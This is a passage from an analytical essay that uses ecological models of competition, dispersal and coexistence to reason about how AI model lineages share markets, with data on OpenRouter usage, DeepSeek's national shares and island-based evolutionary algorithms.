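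*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. In the standard competition–colonization model, a stronger newcomer would instead keep spreading through its rival's patches. Fradkin also found that apps commonly use several models at once, and that some releases mainly attract new users rather than taking them from competitors. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey use both open and closed models, while 29 percent use only open ones and 21 percent only closed.

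This is partly because models are good at different steps of the same job. *MTRouter* (2026) describes software that learns which model to call at each step of a long task. On a difficult exam, the software used a Kimi model for browsing about twice as often as that model's overall share of the work would predict, and favoured GPT-5 for running Python code and DeepSeek for search. Adding a stronger model to such a system needn't remove the others.

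Habit also slows switching. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than those who came later. The investment firm a16z argues that the model was the first to solve these users' problem, so they had little reason to leave. Contracts would add a further delay. If better rivals can appear at any time of year, an annual contract delays a switch by six months on average. Open models take only two to five months to match a closed one, so a customer with fixed needs and an improving open supplier may no longer have a reason to switch at renewal.

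These delays depart from the tradeoff model in two ways, both of which generally favour coexistence. First, takeover takes time. Hosted access comes close to the case in Pacala and Rees's model where both competitors reach every patch constantly and share a fraction *m*/(γ + *m*) of the patches, where *m* is the rate at which patches are cleared and γ is the rate of exclusion. Suppose customers start from scratch every five years on average (*m* = 0.2) and the stronger lineage needs two years to win all of a customer's work (γ = 0.5). The two lineages then share 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent, of customers. If winning the work takes a month (γ = 12), they share fewer than 2 percent.

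The other departure is that the takeover may never finish. A customer who permanently gives routine work to one lineage and hard problems to another effectively has two patches with different conditions. Both lineages then persist through species sorting rather than a competition–colonization tradeoff, so their coexistence doesn't require vacancies or a difference in colonization rates. It ends if one lineage becomes the better choice for both kinds of work.

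Resistance to switching protects whichever lineage is already there, as an Allee threshold does, so contracts and habit can keep a weaker lineage out as well as help one that is already established.

### Vacancies and first arrivals

The tradeoff model needs local losses to keep creating empty patches, and there is little data on such losses for AI. Mozilla's survey provides the closest evidence. Operational problems distinguished teams that had given up open models from those that still used them, while cost and compliance mattered about equally to both groups. This looks more like local loss than displacement by a better rival. But the published figures don't establish whether the teams that left then used a closed model or nothing, and a team that switched immediately left no empty patch. The long life of the most downloaded models suggests that losses are low, which in the model is bad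 for weaker competitors.

A growing market can make up for low losses. Suppose the number of patches grows at rate *g* and new ones start empty. Each lineage's share of the total then shrinks by an extra *g* per year unless it colonizes, which has the same effect on shares as a higher loss rate. The weaker lineage survives if

c₂ > c₁²/(m + g)

In the earlier example, the stronger competitor has a colonization rate of 0.2 and the weaker one has a rate of 0.8. If the loss rate is 0.05 and the number of patches is constant, the weaker competitor needs a rate above 0.8 to persist, so it just fails. If the number of patches grows by 5 percent a year, it needs only a rate above 0.4, and it settles at 25 percent of the patches. It declines again once growth stops. If growth exceeds 15 percent a year, the stronger lineage's share shrinks even though it keeps adding patches.

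The number of Spaces, which are apps that run on Hugging Face, rose from about 1 million to 1.44 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Not every new app is an open patch, since its developer may have chosen a model before writing any code, and many probably have no users. Still, growth is a more plausible source of openings for AI lineages than shutdowns are, so today's variety could be partly a product of expansion and could shrink when the market matures.

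Which lineage reaches an opening first depends on the kind of opening. The platform's owner installs a phone's built-in model before the customer switches the phone on, and the customer has no say. On a new kind of task, the strongest lineages usually arrive first, because no others can do the work. Mozilla estimates that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months before open ones could. Cheaper open models follow once they are capable enough.

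This order suggests the tradeoff might exist with the roles reversed. On routine work, a cheap and capable open model can be the stronger competitor, since it can take customers from an expensive closed one. The closed lineage then survives by being first to reach new kinds of work, much as a weaker plant survives by reaching bare ground. It would depend on new kinds of work continuing to appear, and on earning enough during its few months' lead to pay for the next model. This is an inference from benchmark lags and prices, and no one appears to have tested it.

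### Verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict for AI lineages | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is stable | Holds for the hardest work, but not across tasks once price counts | Which lineage replaced which when customers switched, by task and over several releases |
| The stronger displaces the weaker on arrival | Mostly false, since displacement is often slow or partial | The share of a customer's work that the old lineage keeps 1, 6 and 12 months after a stronger one arrives |
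| The stronger spreads more slowly | True of copied weights today, because of size and secrecy, but false of hosted access | Running copies at a fixed age, for open models of equal size and price but different ability |
| Patches keep falling vacant | Doubtful for shutdowns, more likely for growth | How often users drop a model without replacing it, counted separately from new sites and customers |
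| The weaker reaches vacancies first | True on some devices and offline, usually false for new kinds of work | The date each lineage first served newly opened sites, customers and tasks |

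## How much movement ends coexistence

Even if all five premises held for some group of AI lineages, the weaker ones could still disappear if movement became easier for everyone. In the tradeoff model, the weaker competitor survives if *c*₂ is larger than *c*₁²/*m*. Dividing both sides by *c*₁ turns this into a condition on relative speed:

c₂/c₁ > c₁/m

The left side is the weaker competitor's speed advantage. Multiplying every colonization rate by *k* doesn't change this advantage, because *k* cancels. The right side becomes *kc*₁/*m*, so the weaker competitor needs an advantage *k* times as large.

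In the running example (*c*₁ = 0.2, *c*₂ = 0.8 and *m* = 0.1 per year), the weaker competitor colonizes four times as fast as the stronger and needs to be more than twice as fast to survive. Doubling both colonization rates leaves the ratio at four but raises the threshold from two to four, which puts the weaker competitor at the edge of extinction. The table gives the equilibrium for other values of *k*, in percentages of all patches.

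| *k* | Stronger | Weaker | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Both competitors persist only while *k* is between 0.5 and 2. Below that range the stronger one can't replace its losses, and above it the weaker one can't. The weaker competitor is four times as fast as the stronger one, and the top of the range is four times the bottom. These two ratios are equal for any rates, so a weaker competitor ten times as fast as its rival could survive alongside it over a tenfold range of movement.

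Livingston and colleagues tested this prediction with their two strains of *Pseudomonas* bacteria. Each landscape was a plate of 96 wells, and once a day the researchers seeded a fresh plate with a diluted mixture of the strains. They cut colonization by 70 or 90 percent in two treatments, one in which the faster colonizer had quickly died out and one in which both strains had persisted. As their model predicted, the 70 percent cut helped both strains persist, while the 90 percent cut eliminated the stronger competitor. The running example behaves the same way if it starts at *k* = 3, where only the stronger competitor survives. A 70 percent cut brings *k* to 0.9, where both persist, and a 90 percent cut brings it to 0.3, where only the weaker competitor survives.

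In the main experiment, half of the plates on which the model predicted both strains would persist lost one of them. Four lost the colonizer and two lost the competitor. Livingston and colleagues think the likely cause was variation in colonization between transfers. They set the colonization rates themselves, so the experiment supports the model's calculations but doesn't show that such tradeoffs arise naturally.

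### Rough values for AI

Since growth in the number of patches, at rate *g*, acts like extra local loss, the condition in a growing market becomes

c₂/c₁ > c₁/(m + g)

No one has measured these rates for AI lineages, so the following values are only illustrative.

- **Local loss.** Suppose a model version stays in service for a year, and its retirement leaves the customer open to any lineage. Then *m* = 1 per year. This is generous to the weaker lineage, since many customers simply move to the same developer's next version.
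- **Growth.** Suppose installed AI computing triples every year and all the new capacity starts uncommitted. Then *g* = ln 3, or about 1.1.
- **Spread.** Suppose a strong new release goes from 1 percent of providers to 90 percent in a month. In Levins's equation without losses, the ratio of occupied to empty patches grows exponentially at rate *c*. That ratio rises from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891, so *c*₁ = ln(891) × 12, or about 82 per year.

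The weaker lineage would then have to spread about 39 times as fast as the stronger (82/2.1) and get from 1 to 90 percent of providers in about 19 hours. These estimates depend heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the assumptions | Speed advantage needed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| The release takes a week to spread | 170 |
| The release takes a year to spread | 3.2 |
| Versions stay in service for three months | 16 |
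| Versions stay in service for three years | 57 |
| Only one retirement in ten leaves an opening | 68 |
| Computing grows fivefold a year | 31 |
| Computing stops growing | 82 |
| Computing stops growing and only one retirement in ten leaves an opening | 815 |

The speed of spread has the most direct effect on the required advantage, which is proportional to it. Loss and growth are added together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. While computing triples every year, the required advantage can't exceed 74, even if no version is ever retired, but this limit disappears once growth stops. Faster networks would make little difference, because transferring the weights takes hours and people's decisions take up most of the assumed month.

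These numbers look hopeless for weaker lineages because they are calculated as if a model took over a provider as soon as it arrived. Displacement is often slower. If a stronger lineage needs two years to go from 1 to 90 percent of customers, *c*₁ is 3.4 and the required advantage is only 1.6. The estimate therefore depends more on how fast models displace others than on how fast they become available.

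It also assumes that occupied patches send out the colonists. For most AI lineages a central supplier does, like the mainland in the island version of Levins's model. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the rates at which the two suppliers reach each patch that is open to them, and let *M* = *m* + *g*. If the stronger lineage still displaces the weaker on arrival, the weaker settles at

p₂ = s₂M/[(s₁ + M)(s₁ + s₂ + M)]

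This is above zero for any positive *s*₂, so the weaker lineage needs no speed advantage, though its share can be tiny. If each supplier could fill 90 percent of empty providers in a month, both rates would be about 28 per year. The stronger lineage would then hold 93 percent of providers and the weaker about 3 percent. If each supplier could fill that many in a week, the weaker lineage would hold less than 1 percent.

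With central supply, faster movement makes the weaker lineage rarer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as its supplier continues to provide it. A commercial developer may not be able to do that with 1 percent of the market, but a government or foundation that didn't need the revenue could maintain the lineage much longer.

### When different patches favour different competitors

In these calculations one lineage is stronger everywhere. Movement has a different effect when each competitor is the best in some patches. The ecologists Nicolas Mouquet and Michel Loreau modelled this case in 2003, using source–sink dynamics. *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities* (Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2011) gives a slightly modified version of their model.

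In this model, each community consists of many small sites that hold one individual each. Species reproduce at different rates in different communities. A fraction *a* of their offspring leave and are divided equally among the other communities, and the rest stay. Newcomers can settle only in vacant sites, so nobody displaces a resident. If *P*ᵢₖ is the fraction of sites in community *k* that species *i* occupies, then

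dPᵢₖ/dt = [Iᵢₖ + (1 − a)cᵢₖPᵢₖ] × Vₖ − mPᵢₖ

Here *c*ᵢₖ is the species' reproductive rate in that community, *I*ᵢₖ is the rate at which its offspring arrive from elsewhere, *V*ₖ is the fraction of sites vacant, and *m* is the death rate.

Two communities are enough to show how movement affects coexistence. Suppose species A has a reproductive rate of 5 in the first community and 3 in the second, species B has rates of 1 and 4, and the death rate is 0.2.

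- Without movement, A excludes B from the first community and B excludes A from the second. Each community has one species and the region has two.
- With a little movement, both species live in both communities, because each receives immigrants where it is the weaker competitor.
- If more than about 17 percent of offspring leave, B dies out everywhere. A's emigrants fill vacancies in the second community, while B's emigrants land where they reproduce poorly. A is only second best in the second community, but it has the higher average, 4 against 2.5.

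Local diversity therefore rises and then falls as movement increases, while regional diversity only falls. The 17 percent figure applies only to this example. Mouquet and colleagues simulated 2,000 metacommunities of 20 species and 20 communities, with a death rate of 0.2 and a maximum reproductive rate of about 5, and varied *a* from 0 to 1. The number of species per community peaked at intermediate movement, except when all species were exactly equal across the region. The closer the species were to this equality, the more movement they tolerated.

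Destroying patches also has a different effect here than in the tradeoff model, where the best competitors die out first. In one simulation, Mouquet and colleagues removed two of ten communities. The two species that had been the best competitors there soon died out, and a third died out later because it was now a weaker competitor than the others on average across the remaining communities. The species that died out in this delayed way were generally the weaker regional competitors, and the best ones sometimes benefited.

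Diversity doesn't always rise and then fall as movement increases, though. Haegeman and Loreau (2014), in *General Relationships between Consumer Dispersal, Resource Dispersal and Metacommunity Diversity*, let both the competing species and their resource move. They assumed that some species are specialists, which use the resource very efficiently in particular patches, and others are generalists, which are never the best in any patch but do better on average. In their model, the effect of movement on diversity depends on whether the species or the resource moves.

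| | Resource stays in its patch | Resource moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors hardly move | The best specialist wins in each patch | The best specialist of all excludes the others and lives in a single patch |
| Competitors move freely | Between one species and as many as there are patches | The best generalist excludes the others |

When competitors move freely between patches but the resource doesn't, each patch's supply is in effect a separate resource, and different species can live on different supplies. In Haegeman and Loreau's simulations of five patches and 20 species, one to five species survived under these conditions.

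Hosted access resembles movement of the resource, since customers' requests and money travel to the model. By this analogy, stopping the export of weights but allowing hosted access puts lineages in the top right of the table, where a single lineage can serve every market from one place. The analogy is closest when requests from different countries are interchangeable. If customers in each country want something different, such as fluency in their own language, demand stays divided by country and specialists have a better chance.

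### Experiments that varied dispersal

A 2006 meta-analysis by Marc Cadotte combined the results of dispersal experiments. Local diversity rose as dispersal went from weak to moderate, as the theory predicts. With strong dispersal, diversity fell in some studies and stayed the same in others. Myers and Harms (2009) note that the plant studies showed no relationship between dispersal and diversity, perhaps because there were so few of them. They report that the meta-analysis covered 37 experiments, nine on plants and 28 on animals, whereas Haegeman and Loreau report 50.

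*Seed arrival, ecological filters, and plant species richness* is a meta-analysis by Myers and Harms of 62 experiments on plants. Adding seeds generally increased the number of species at a site, and the effect was 70 percent larger in disturbed communities, probably because disturbance creates openings. These experiments show that a shortage of arrivals often limits local diversity, but they are less informative about the point at which movement becomes harmful.

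Kneitel and Miller (2003), in *Dispersal Rates Affect Species Composition in Metacommunities of Sarracenia purpurea Inquilines*, looked in the field for the amount of movement that ends coexistence. They studied small communities of protozoa in the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants in Florida. They grouped the leaves in fives and mixed a little water between leaves in each group every week, every two weeks or not at all. After eight weeks, leaves without mosquito larvae, which eat protozoa, had the most species when mixed every two weeks. In leaves with larvae, movement made no difference to the number of species. The number of species per group of leaves rose with movement, although the theory predicts a fall. Kneitel and Miller suggest that arrivals were replacing populations that would otherwise have died out.

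*An experimental test of source-sink dynamics in a multitrophic metacommunity* used communities at different temperatures, which is closer to Mouquet and Loreau's assumptions. Communities had the most species when half of each community dispersed. As movement increased, the dominant species changed from a strong local competitor to a strong regional one, as in the two-community example. But moving just 1 percent of a community could already change which species did well there.

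An experiment on algae shows most directly how movement can undo a refuge. Matthiessen, Mielke and Sommer (2010), in *Dispersal decreases diversity in heterogeneous metacommunities by enhancing regional competition*, grew nine species in 48 plates of six wells. Half of the plates had a different light level in each well, and the others were bright throughout. Over 30 days, the researchers mixed about 1 percent of the algae between a plate's wells up to 30 times. In the plates with uneven light, more mixing reduced local diversity. Other species had persisted in the dim wells because the strongest competitor grew slowly there, but regular arrivals from brighter wells made up for its slow growth. In the uniformly bright plates, the strongest competitor made up 90 percent of the algae at every level of mixing.

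The bright plates also had more light on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variation between wells. The effect of mixing within the uneven plates doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a place where a strong competitor can grow, but only slowly, is a refuge for weaker ones only while few of the strong competitor's members arrive. If this result from algae extends to AI lineages, a country where a leading lineage is awkward to run might similarly lose its local alternatives if the leader's developer kept sending support from richer markets.

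Other results depend on the setting:

- *Habitat patch size alters the importance of dispersal for species diversity* reports that movement increased the number of freshwater species in small patches and had no effect in large ones.
- In *Habitat isolation reduces intra- and interspecific biodiversity and stability*, more movement made zooplankton communities more diverse. Without it, three types dominated.
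- According to *Predator Dispersal Determines the Effect of Connectivity on Prey Diversity*, earlier experiments found that movement reduced regional diversity when communities differed in their species or conditions, but not when they started out alike. Even then, competition had to be strong enough to eliminate the same species everywhere.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experimental methods. The review *Dispersal and diversity in experimental metacommunities* (2016) found that three widely used methods make either the communities or the species more alike than the theory assumes. Mixing water from several containers, for example, moves every species at the same rate, so it can't show how differences in colonizing ability affect the results. The experiments support the claim that moderate movement often increases local diversity, but they give no general figure for how much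 movement is too much.

### Uneven habitats and networks

In *Habitat heterogeneity and dispersal network structure as drivers of metacommunity dynamics*, Bernardi, Doimo and colleagues (2026) study species that compete for free space and can't displace residents. A species' fitness is its colonization rate divided by its local loss rate. They proved that if all patches are alike and equally well connected, species can coexist only if their fitness is exactly equal. In one simulation of 25 patches, a 1 percent difference in fitness was enough to eliminate the less fit species, although it declined slowly and was for a time the more abundant of the two.

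If local loss rates vary between patches, each species can be the fittest in some of them. For a large number of species and movement between all patches, Bernardi and colleagues found that all the species persist if

v² > γR²/(R − 1)

Here *R* is the average fitness, *v*² is the variance of each species' fitness across patches, and γ is the gap between the average species and the weakest one, multiplied by the number of species. With *R* = 2 and γ = 1, the variance has to exceed 4 for all the species to coexist, so a species' fitness must typically vary between patches by as much as its average value. With less variation, only some of the species can coexist.

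This formula can be tested in the same way as the tradeoff model, by doubling every colonization rate. Doing so doubles *R* and γ and quadruples the variance. The variance now has to exceed 10.7, which corresponds to 2.7 at the old rates. The patches therefore need to differ less than before, so faster movement makes coexistence easier, which is the opposite of the result at the start of the section.

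The difference comes from what varies between patches. In Mouquet and Loreau's model, species reproduce at different rates in different places but die at the same rate everywhere, so thorough mixing of their offspring erases any local advantage. In the model of Bernardi and colleagues, patches differ in how long a species lasts once it has settled, and mixing the arrivals doesn't change that. For AI lineages, a barrier that keeps removing a strong rival, such as a regulator withdrawing the rival's licence, might therefore remain more effective as movement increases than one that only makes the rival less profitable. This is only a hypothesis, because neither model was designed for this comparison.

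Coexistence also depends on how the patches are linked. In simulations by Bernardi and colleagues (2026) with five species and 100 patches, more species persisted when each patch was linked to fewer others. The researchers adjusted loss rates to keep average fitness the same, so the difference came from the pattern of links. *A novel metric for species vulnerability and coexistence in spatially-extended ecosystems* (Bernardi, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that irregular links can allow somewhat unequal species to coexist in identical patches, although adding a third species narrows the range in which the first two can coexist. A public repository from which anyone can download a model comes close to linking every patch to every other, which was the least favourable arrangement for coexistence in the 2026 simulations.

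In the resource-competition model of *Consequences of varying regional heterogeneity in source–sink metacommunities*, diversity was highest when both movement and the differences between communities were intermediate.

### Islands in evolutionary algorithms

Programmers have long used barriers to movement to keep populations of software varied. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good solution by repeatedly copying, changing and selecting candidates. If all the candidates compete in one pool, an early leader's descendants can take over before the search has explored the alternatives. Island models divide the candidates into separate populations that only occasionally exchange members. Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) summarize the reasoning in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*: restricted movement slows the spread of advantageous variants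 and so maintains diversity.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write programs that evolve separately on several islands. Every four hours, the system deletes all the programs on the worse-scoring half of the islands and restarts each of these with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. The islands are isolated between resets, and each reset amounts to local extinction and recolonization on half of them.

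Ten islands form 45 pairs, and after a reset an average of seven pairs have programs from the same source island. If chance alone determined which islands scored worst, two islands would therefore trace back to a common source after an average of 45/7, or about six, resets (roughly 26 hours). The real time is probably shorter because strong islands tend to stay strong. The barriers between islands delay the takeover by one lineage, and the system stays diverse because the language model keeps producing new variants.

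AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each of many types. A program competes mainly with others of its own type, which is closer to species sorting than to a barrier to dispersal. The published tests of AlphaEvolve's components compare it with a version that has no evolution, but not with one that lacks only the islands, so they don't show how much the islands contribute.

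In all these systems, the designers choose the number of islands and the timing of exchanges, and they can restart a failed population from a stored copy. They want one excellent program, so they don't mind if most lineages disappear. No such designer maintains the barriers between competing AI developers.

Peterson and colleagues compared local with random mating in populations of 30 simulated robots. The best score was 4.9 percent higher when robots mated with their nearest available neighbour, but this difference may be due to chance, since there were only ten runs of each kind. The comparison is also a weak test of isolation, because robots could pair at distances of up to 100 metres in a world 25 metres wide, so every robot was within reach. They also reported only scores, not measures of diversity.

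Tighter restrictions had a clearer effect. In another set of trials, robots could mate only inside small zones and died partly at random. With 5, 10 or 15 zones, the population died out in all 48 runs. With 20 zones, it died out in 38 runs and grew out of control in the other 10.

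## National borders and compute stacks as refuges

Many governments control what crosses national borders, whereas a single designer sets up the islands in an evolutionary algorithm. Each government decides which AI services to admit, which technology exports to allow and which developers to support. Together, these decisions determine whether a country can serve as a refuge for a weaker lineage, and for how long.

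### What a border protects against

A border can protect a weaker lineage by keeping stronger rivals out. It can also enclose conditions that favour the local lineage, such as a language that foreign models handle badly, laws about where companies may store data, or subsidies. The local lineage is then no longer the weaker competitor at home, and the lineages can coexist through species sorting.

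While the border is closed, the local lineage has most of the users whether it is weaker than foreign lineages or better suited to local conditions. Opening the border would eventually show which is true. Suppose the local lineage has 90 percent of users when the border opens. If it is weaker and loses half of its remaining users each year, its share falls to about 70 percent after four months, 45 percent after a year and 11 percent after three years. If local conditions favour it for most purposes, its share might also fall to 70 percent as people try the newcomers, but it would then stay there. A survey after four months would give the same result in both cases, so later surveys would be needed to show whether the decline had stopped.

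A local lineage might also survive only because it was there first and customers are slow to switch. To distinguish this from a real local advantage, we need to know how rivals of different sizes fare.

| Test after the border opens | If the border kept out a stronger rival | If local conditions favour the local lineage | If being first protects the local lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small rival enters | It grows and takes over | It stays small | It stays small |
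| A large rival enters with a subsidy, which later ends | It keeps growing | It shrinks again | It keeps its gains |

Governments rarely run such experiments on purpose. Researchers can instead study people who already have access to both lineages, for example by using a VPN to appear to be abroad. But people who go to that trouble probably already prefer the foreign lineage, so their choices would make the local one look weaker than it is.

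### Two networks, one population

Lineages in the same country can also avoid some competition by spreading through different channels. *May the Best Meme Win!* (Sahneh and Scoglio, 2013) models two viruses that compete for the same people but spread through different contact networks. The "viruses" can also be products, such as Android and Apple phones, the paper's example.

Each person, or node, is free of both viruses or has one of them, never both. If *p*₁ᵢ and *p*₂ᵢ are the probabilities that node *i* has virus 1 and virus 2, then

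dp₁ᵢ/dt = β₁(1 − p₁ᵢ − p₂ᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼp₁ⱼ − δ₁p₁ᵢ

dp₂ᵢ/dt = β₂(1 − p₁ᵢ − p₂ᵢ) Σⱼ bᵢⱼp₂ⱼ − δ₂p₂ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if node *j* can pass virus 1 to node *i* and 0 otherwise, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the equivalent for virus 2. The model resembles Levins's, with the infection rate β in place of the colonization rate and the recovery rate δ in place of the local loss rate. Neither virus can take a node from the other, so each can infect only vacant nodes.

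A virus's effective infection rate is τ = β/δ. Without a competitor, it persists if τ is above 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links. Better-connected networks have a larger λ. With a competitor, the virus needs a higher τ to survive and a still higher τ to eliminate the competitor. Between these two thresholds, both persist.

Sahneh and Scoglio proved that if the two networks are identical, the thresholds coincide. The virus with the higher effective rate then eliminates the other, even if the difference is slight, as in Hardin's bank example. If the networks have different central nodes, both viruses persist over a range of rates. A node's centrality depends on its links to other central nodes when the viruses spread only just fast enough to survive, and on its number of links when they spread very fast.

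The overlap between central nodes determines how much the viruses interfere with each other. Let *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ be the centrality of node *i* in the first and second networks (its entries in their dominant eigenvectors). When both viruses are near their minimum rates, virus 1 survives if approximately

τ₁λ₁ > 1 + Q(τ₂λ₂ − 1), where Q = Σuᵢ²vᵢ / Σvᵢ³

Each product is one virus's rate divided by the minimum rate it would need alone. If the networks are identical, *Q* is 1.

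In an example with ten nodes, each of two viruses spreads through a star, in which one hub is linked to each of the other nine nodes. The second virus is 9 percent above its minimum. If both stars have the same hub, *Q* = 1, and the first virus must be more than 9 percent above its own minimum to survive. If the stars have different hubs, *Q* = 5/9, and 5 percent is enough. Both viruses then persist until the first is about 16 percent above its minimum, when it eliminates the second. Separate hubs therefore allow unequal competitors to coexist, but only if the inequality is limited.

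Sahneh and Scoglio also simulated two networks of 1,000 nodes, one that linked nodes close together in space and one that had a few hubs with many links. In one simulation, nodes with many links in one network tended to have many in the other, and virus 2 spread at six times its minimum rate. Virus 1 survived if it spread at more than about three times its own minimum, and it eliminated virus 2 at about 6.6 times. When the well-connected nodes of one network were poorly connected in the other, virus 1 survived more easily but was less able to eliminate virus 2. Sahneh and Scoglio compare this to niche differentiation in ecology, in which species coexist by using different resources.

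### When the first arrival wins

Different networks don't guarantee coexistence, however. In *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, Ye, Anderson and colleagues (2021) studied a version in which each node is a whole population and links can differ in strength and direction. They proved that for almost any network through which one virus spreads, there is a network for the other such that either virus can eliminate its competitor, depending on where each starts. Ecologists call it a priority effect when the outcome depends on which species arrives first. All previously known examples of such network pairs had three populations. Ye and colleagues give a procedure for constructing larger ones and apply it to commuting between 107 Italian provinces.

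A small example with the same equations shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of sites, and each country has its own lineage. Only a lineage's home sites found new sites. If all sites are available, each home site founds them at a rate of 2 per year at home and *b* per year abroad. Every site closes at a rate of 1 per year, and an occupied site is unavailable until it closes.

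- If *b* = 1, both lineages persist. Each holds a third of the sites at home and a sixth abroad, and half of all sites are vacant.
- If *b* = 4, whichever lineage fills both countries first keeps them. It holds 50 percent of sites at home and 67 percent abroad, so only a third of the sites in its rival's country are vacant. Each site the rival opened there would found 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 others a year, too few to replace its losses.

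The threshold is *b* = 2. Coexistence requires each lineage to supply its home market faster than it supplies the foreign one. A border can achieve this without being closed if it slows foreign supply enough.

A weaker lineage needs more protection. If the foreign lineage founds new sites at 4 per year in its own country while the local one still founds only 2, the local lineage survives only when the foreign one founds fewer than 1.33 per year across the border, a third of its rate at home. Arriving first doesn't help the local lineage unless it can also fill the foreign country, because otherwise the stronger lineage survives there and can invade repeatedly.

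This makes a priority effect between the United States and China unlikely at present, since neither country's lineages are close to filling the other's market. It is more plausible in countries that import most of their AI. If two foreign suppliers deliver to such a country at constant rates and neither displaces the other, the equations give each a share proportional to its rate, regardless of which came first. A head start has a lasting effect only if existing users attract new ones, for example because local engineers learn one company's tools and then build products with them.

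### DeepSeek's share by country

The most widely cited estimates of national shares come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open-weight models and a free chatbot, had an estimated market share of 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Its use was low in North America and Europe, and two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

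This pattern fits the idea that borders protect a lineage by keeping rivals out. Microsoft notes that DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. It did poorly in Israel and South Korea, where other services were already established and met local needs. But the countries that restrict American services differ from the others in several ways, each of which could raise DeepSeek's share.

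One is price. Microsoft gives much of the credit to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, are less convinced that price matters to ordinary users. They found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but that most people never notice because nearly every provider has a free version.

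Distribution is another possible explanation. DeepSeek's share was often high where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to Republic World (2026). Microsoft adds that Huawei and others promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecom services. Preinstallation could produce a high share with or without a border, and the head start it gives could last after a border is removed.

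The figure for China is probably far too high as a share of all chatbot use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 155 million weekly users in December 2025, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek, according to QuestMobile data cited in KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025). Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* reported that Doubao was already ahead in August of that year, when DeepSeek was losing market share. The gap had widened by May 2026, when Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026).

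The method behind Microsoft's figures may explain the discrepancy. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how the company estimates AI use from data sent by Windows computers, which they warn is limited for Russia, Iran and partly for China. To account for phones, they assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their other internet use. The services they track include DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but not Doubao. If Microsoft used a similar list for the market shares, the 89 percent would be DeepSeek's share of a group that excludes Doubao, its largest competitor.

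The three leading apps in QuestMobile's figures are all Chinese. About 77 percent of people who use AI apps in China use Doubao, 33 percent use Qwen and 26 percent use DeepSeek. These shares add up to 136 percent, so many people use more than one. China's border therefore shelters several lineages, but not from each other, and DeepSeek has lost ground to domestic rivals.

Wang and Siler-Evans provide a separate check on the rest of the world by counting visits to chatbot websites. Chinese models' share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But American models had about 93 percent in August 2025, so the Chinese share can't have been much above 7 percent by then. This temporary surge suggests that early users of a free chatbot are not very loyal, which is evidence against a strong priority effect. However, website visits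 exclude phone apps, so they may miss much of DeepSeek's use.

The same count broadly matches Microsoft's on where Chinese models are strong. These models had more than 10 percent of visits in 30 countries and 20 percent in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy had much influence on individual users, although it may matter for large contracts.

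The next update in the series, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), reports total AI use by country but gives no new shares for DeepSeek. The late-2025 estimates are therefore weak evidence of DeepSeek's share in Russia or Belarus today. A better test of the border's effect would compare use in one country before and after a change in access, with data from phones as well as computers.

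### Local advantages that fade

A local advantage can disappear quickly, as it did in South Korea. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. AI use among Koreans of working age rose from 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to 31 percent in the second half and 37 percent in early 2026. By late 2025 the country had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States.

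Besides improved Korean, Microsoft credits government policy and a craze for images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, which brought in millions of first-time users. The figures measure total use, so some of ChatGPT's growth may have come from new users rather than from Korean competitors. Still, ChatGPT, a foreign lineage, lost a serious handicap as its Korean improved.

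The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere in Asia. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between English and Japanese scores narrowed from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 36 percent in Thailand and 34 percent in Japan. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in Asia to better performance in local languages. A lineage whose only advantage is its language will probably lose that refuge as general models improve.

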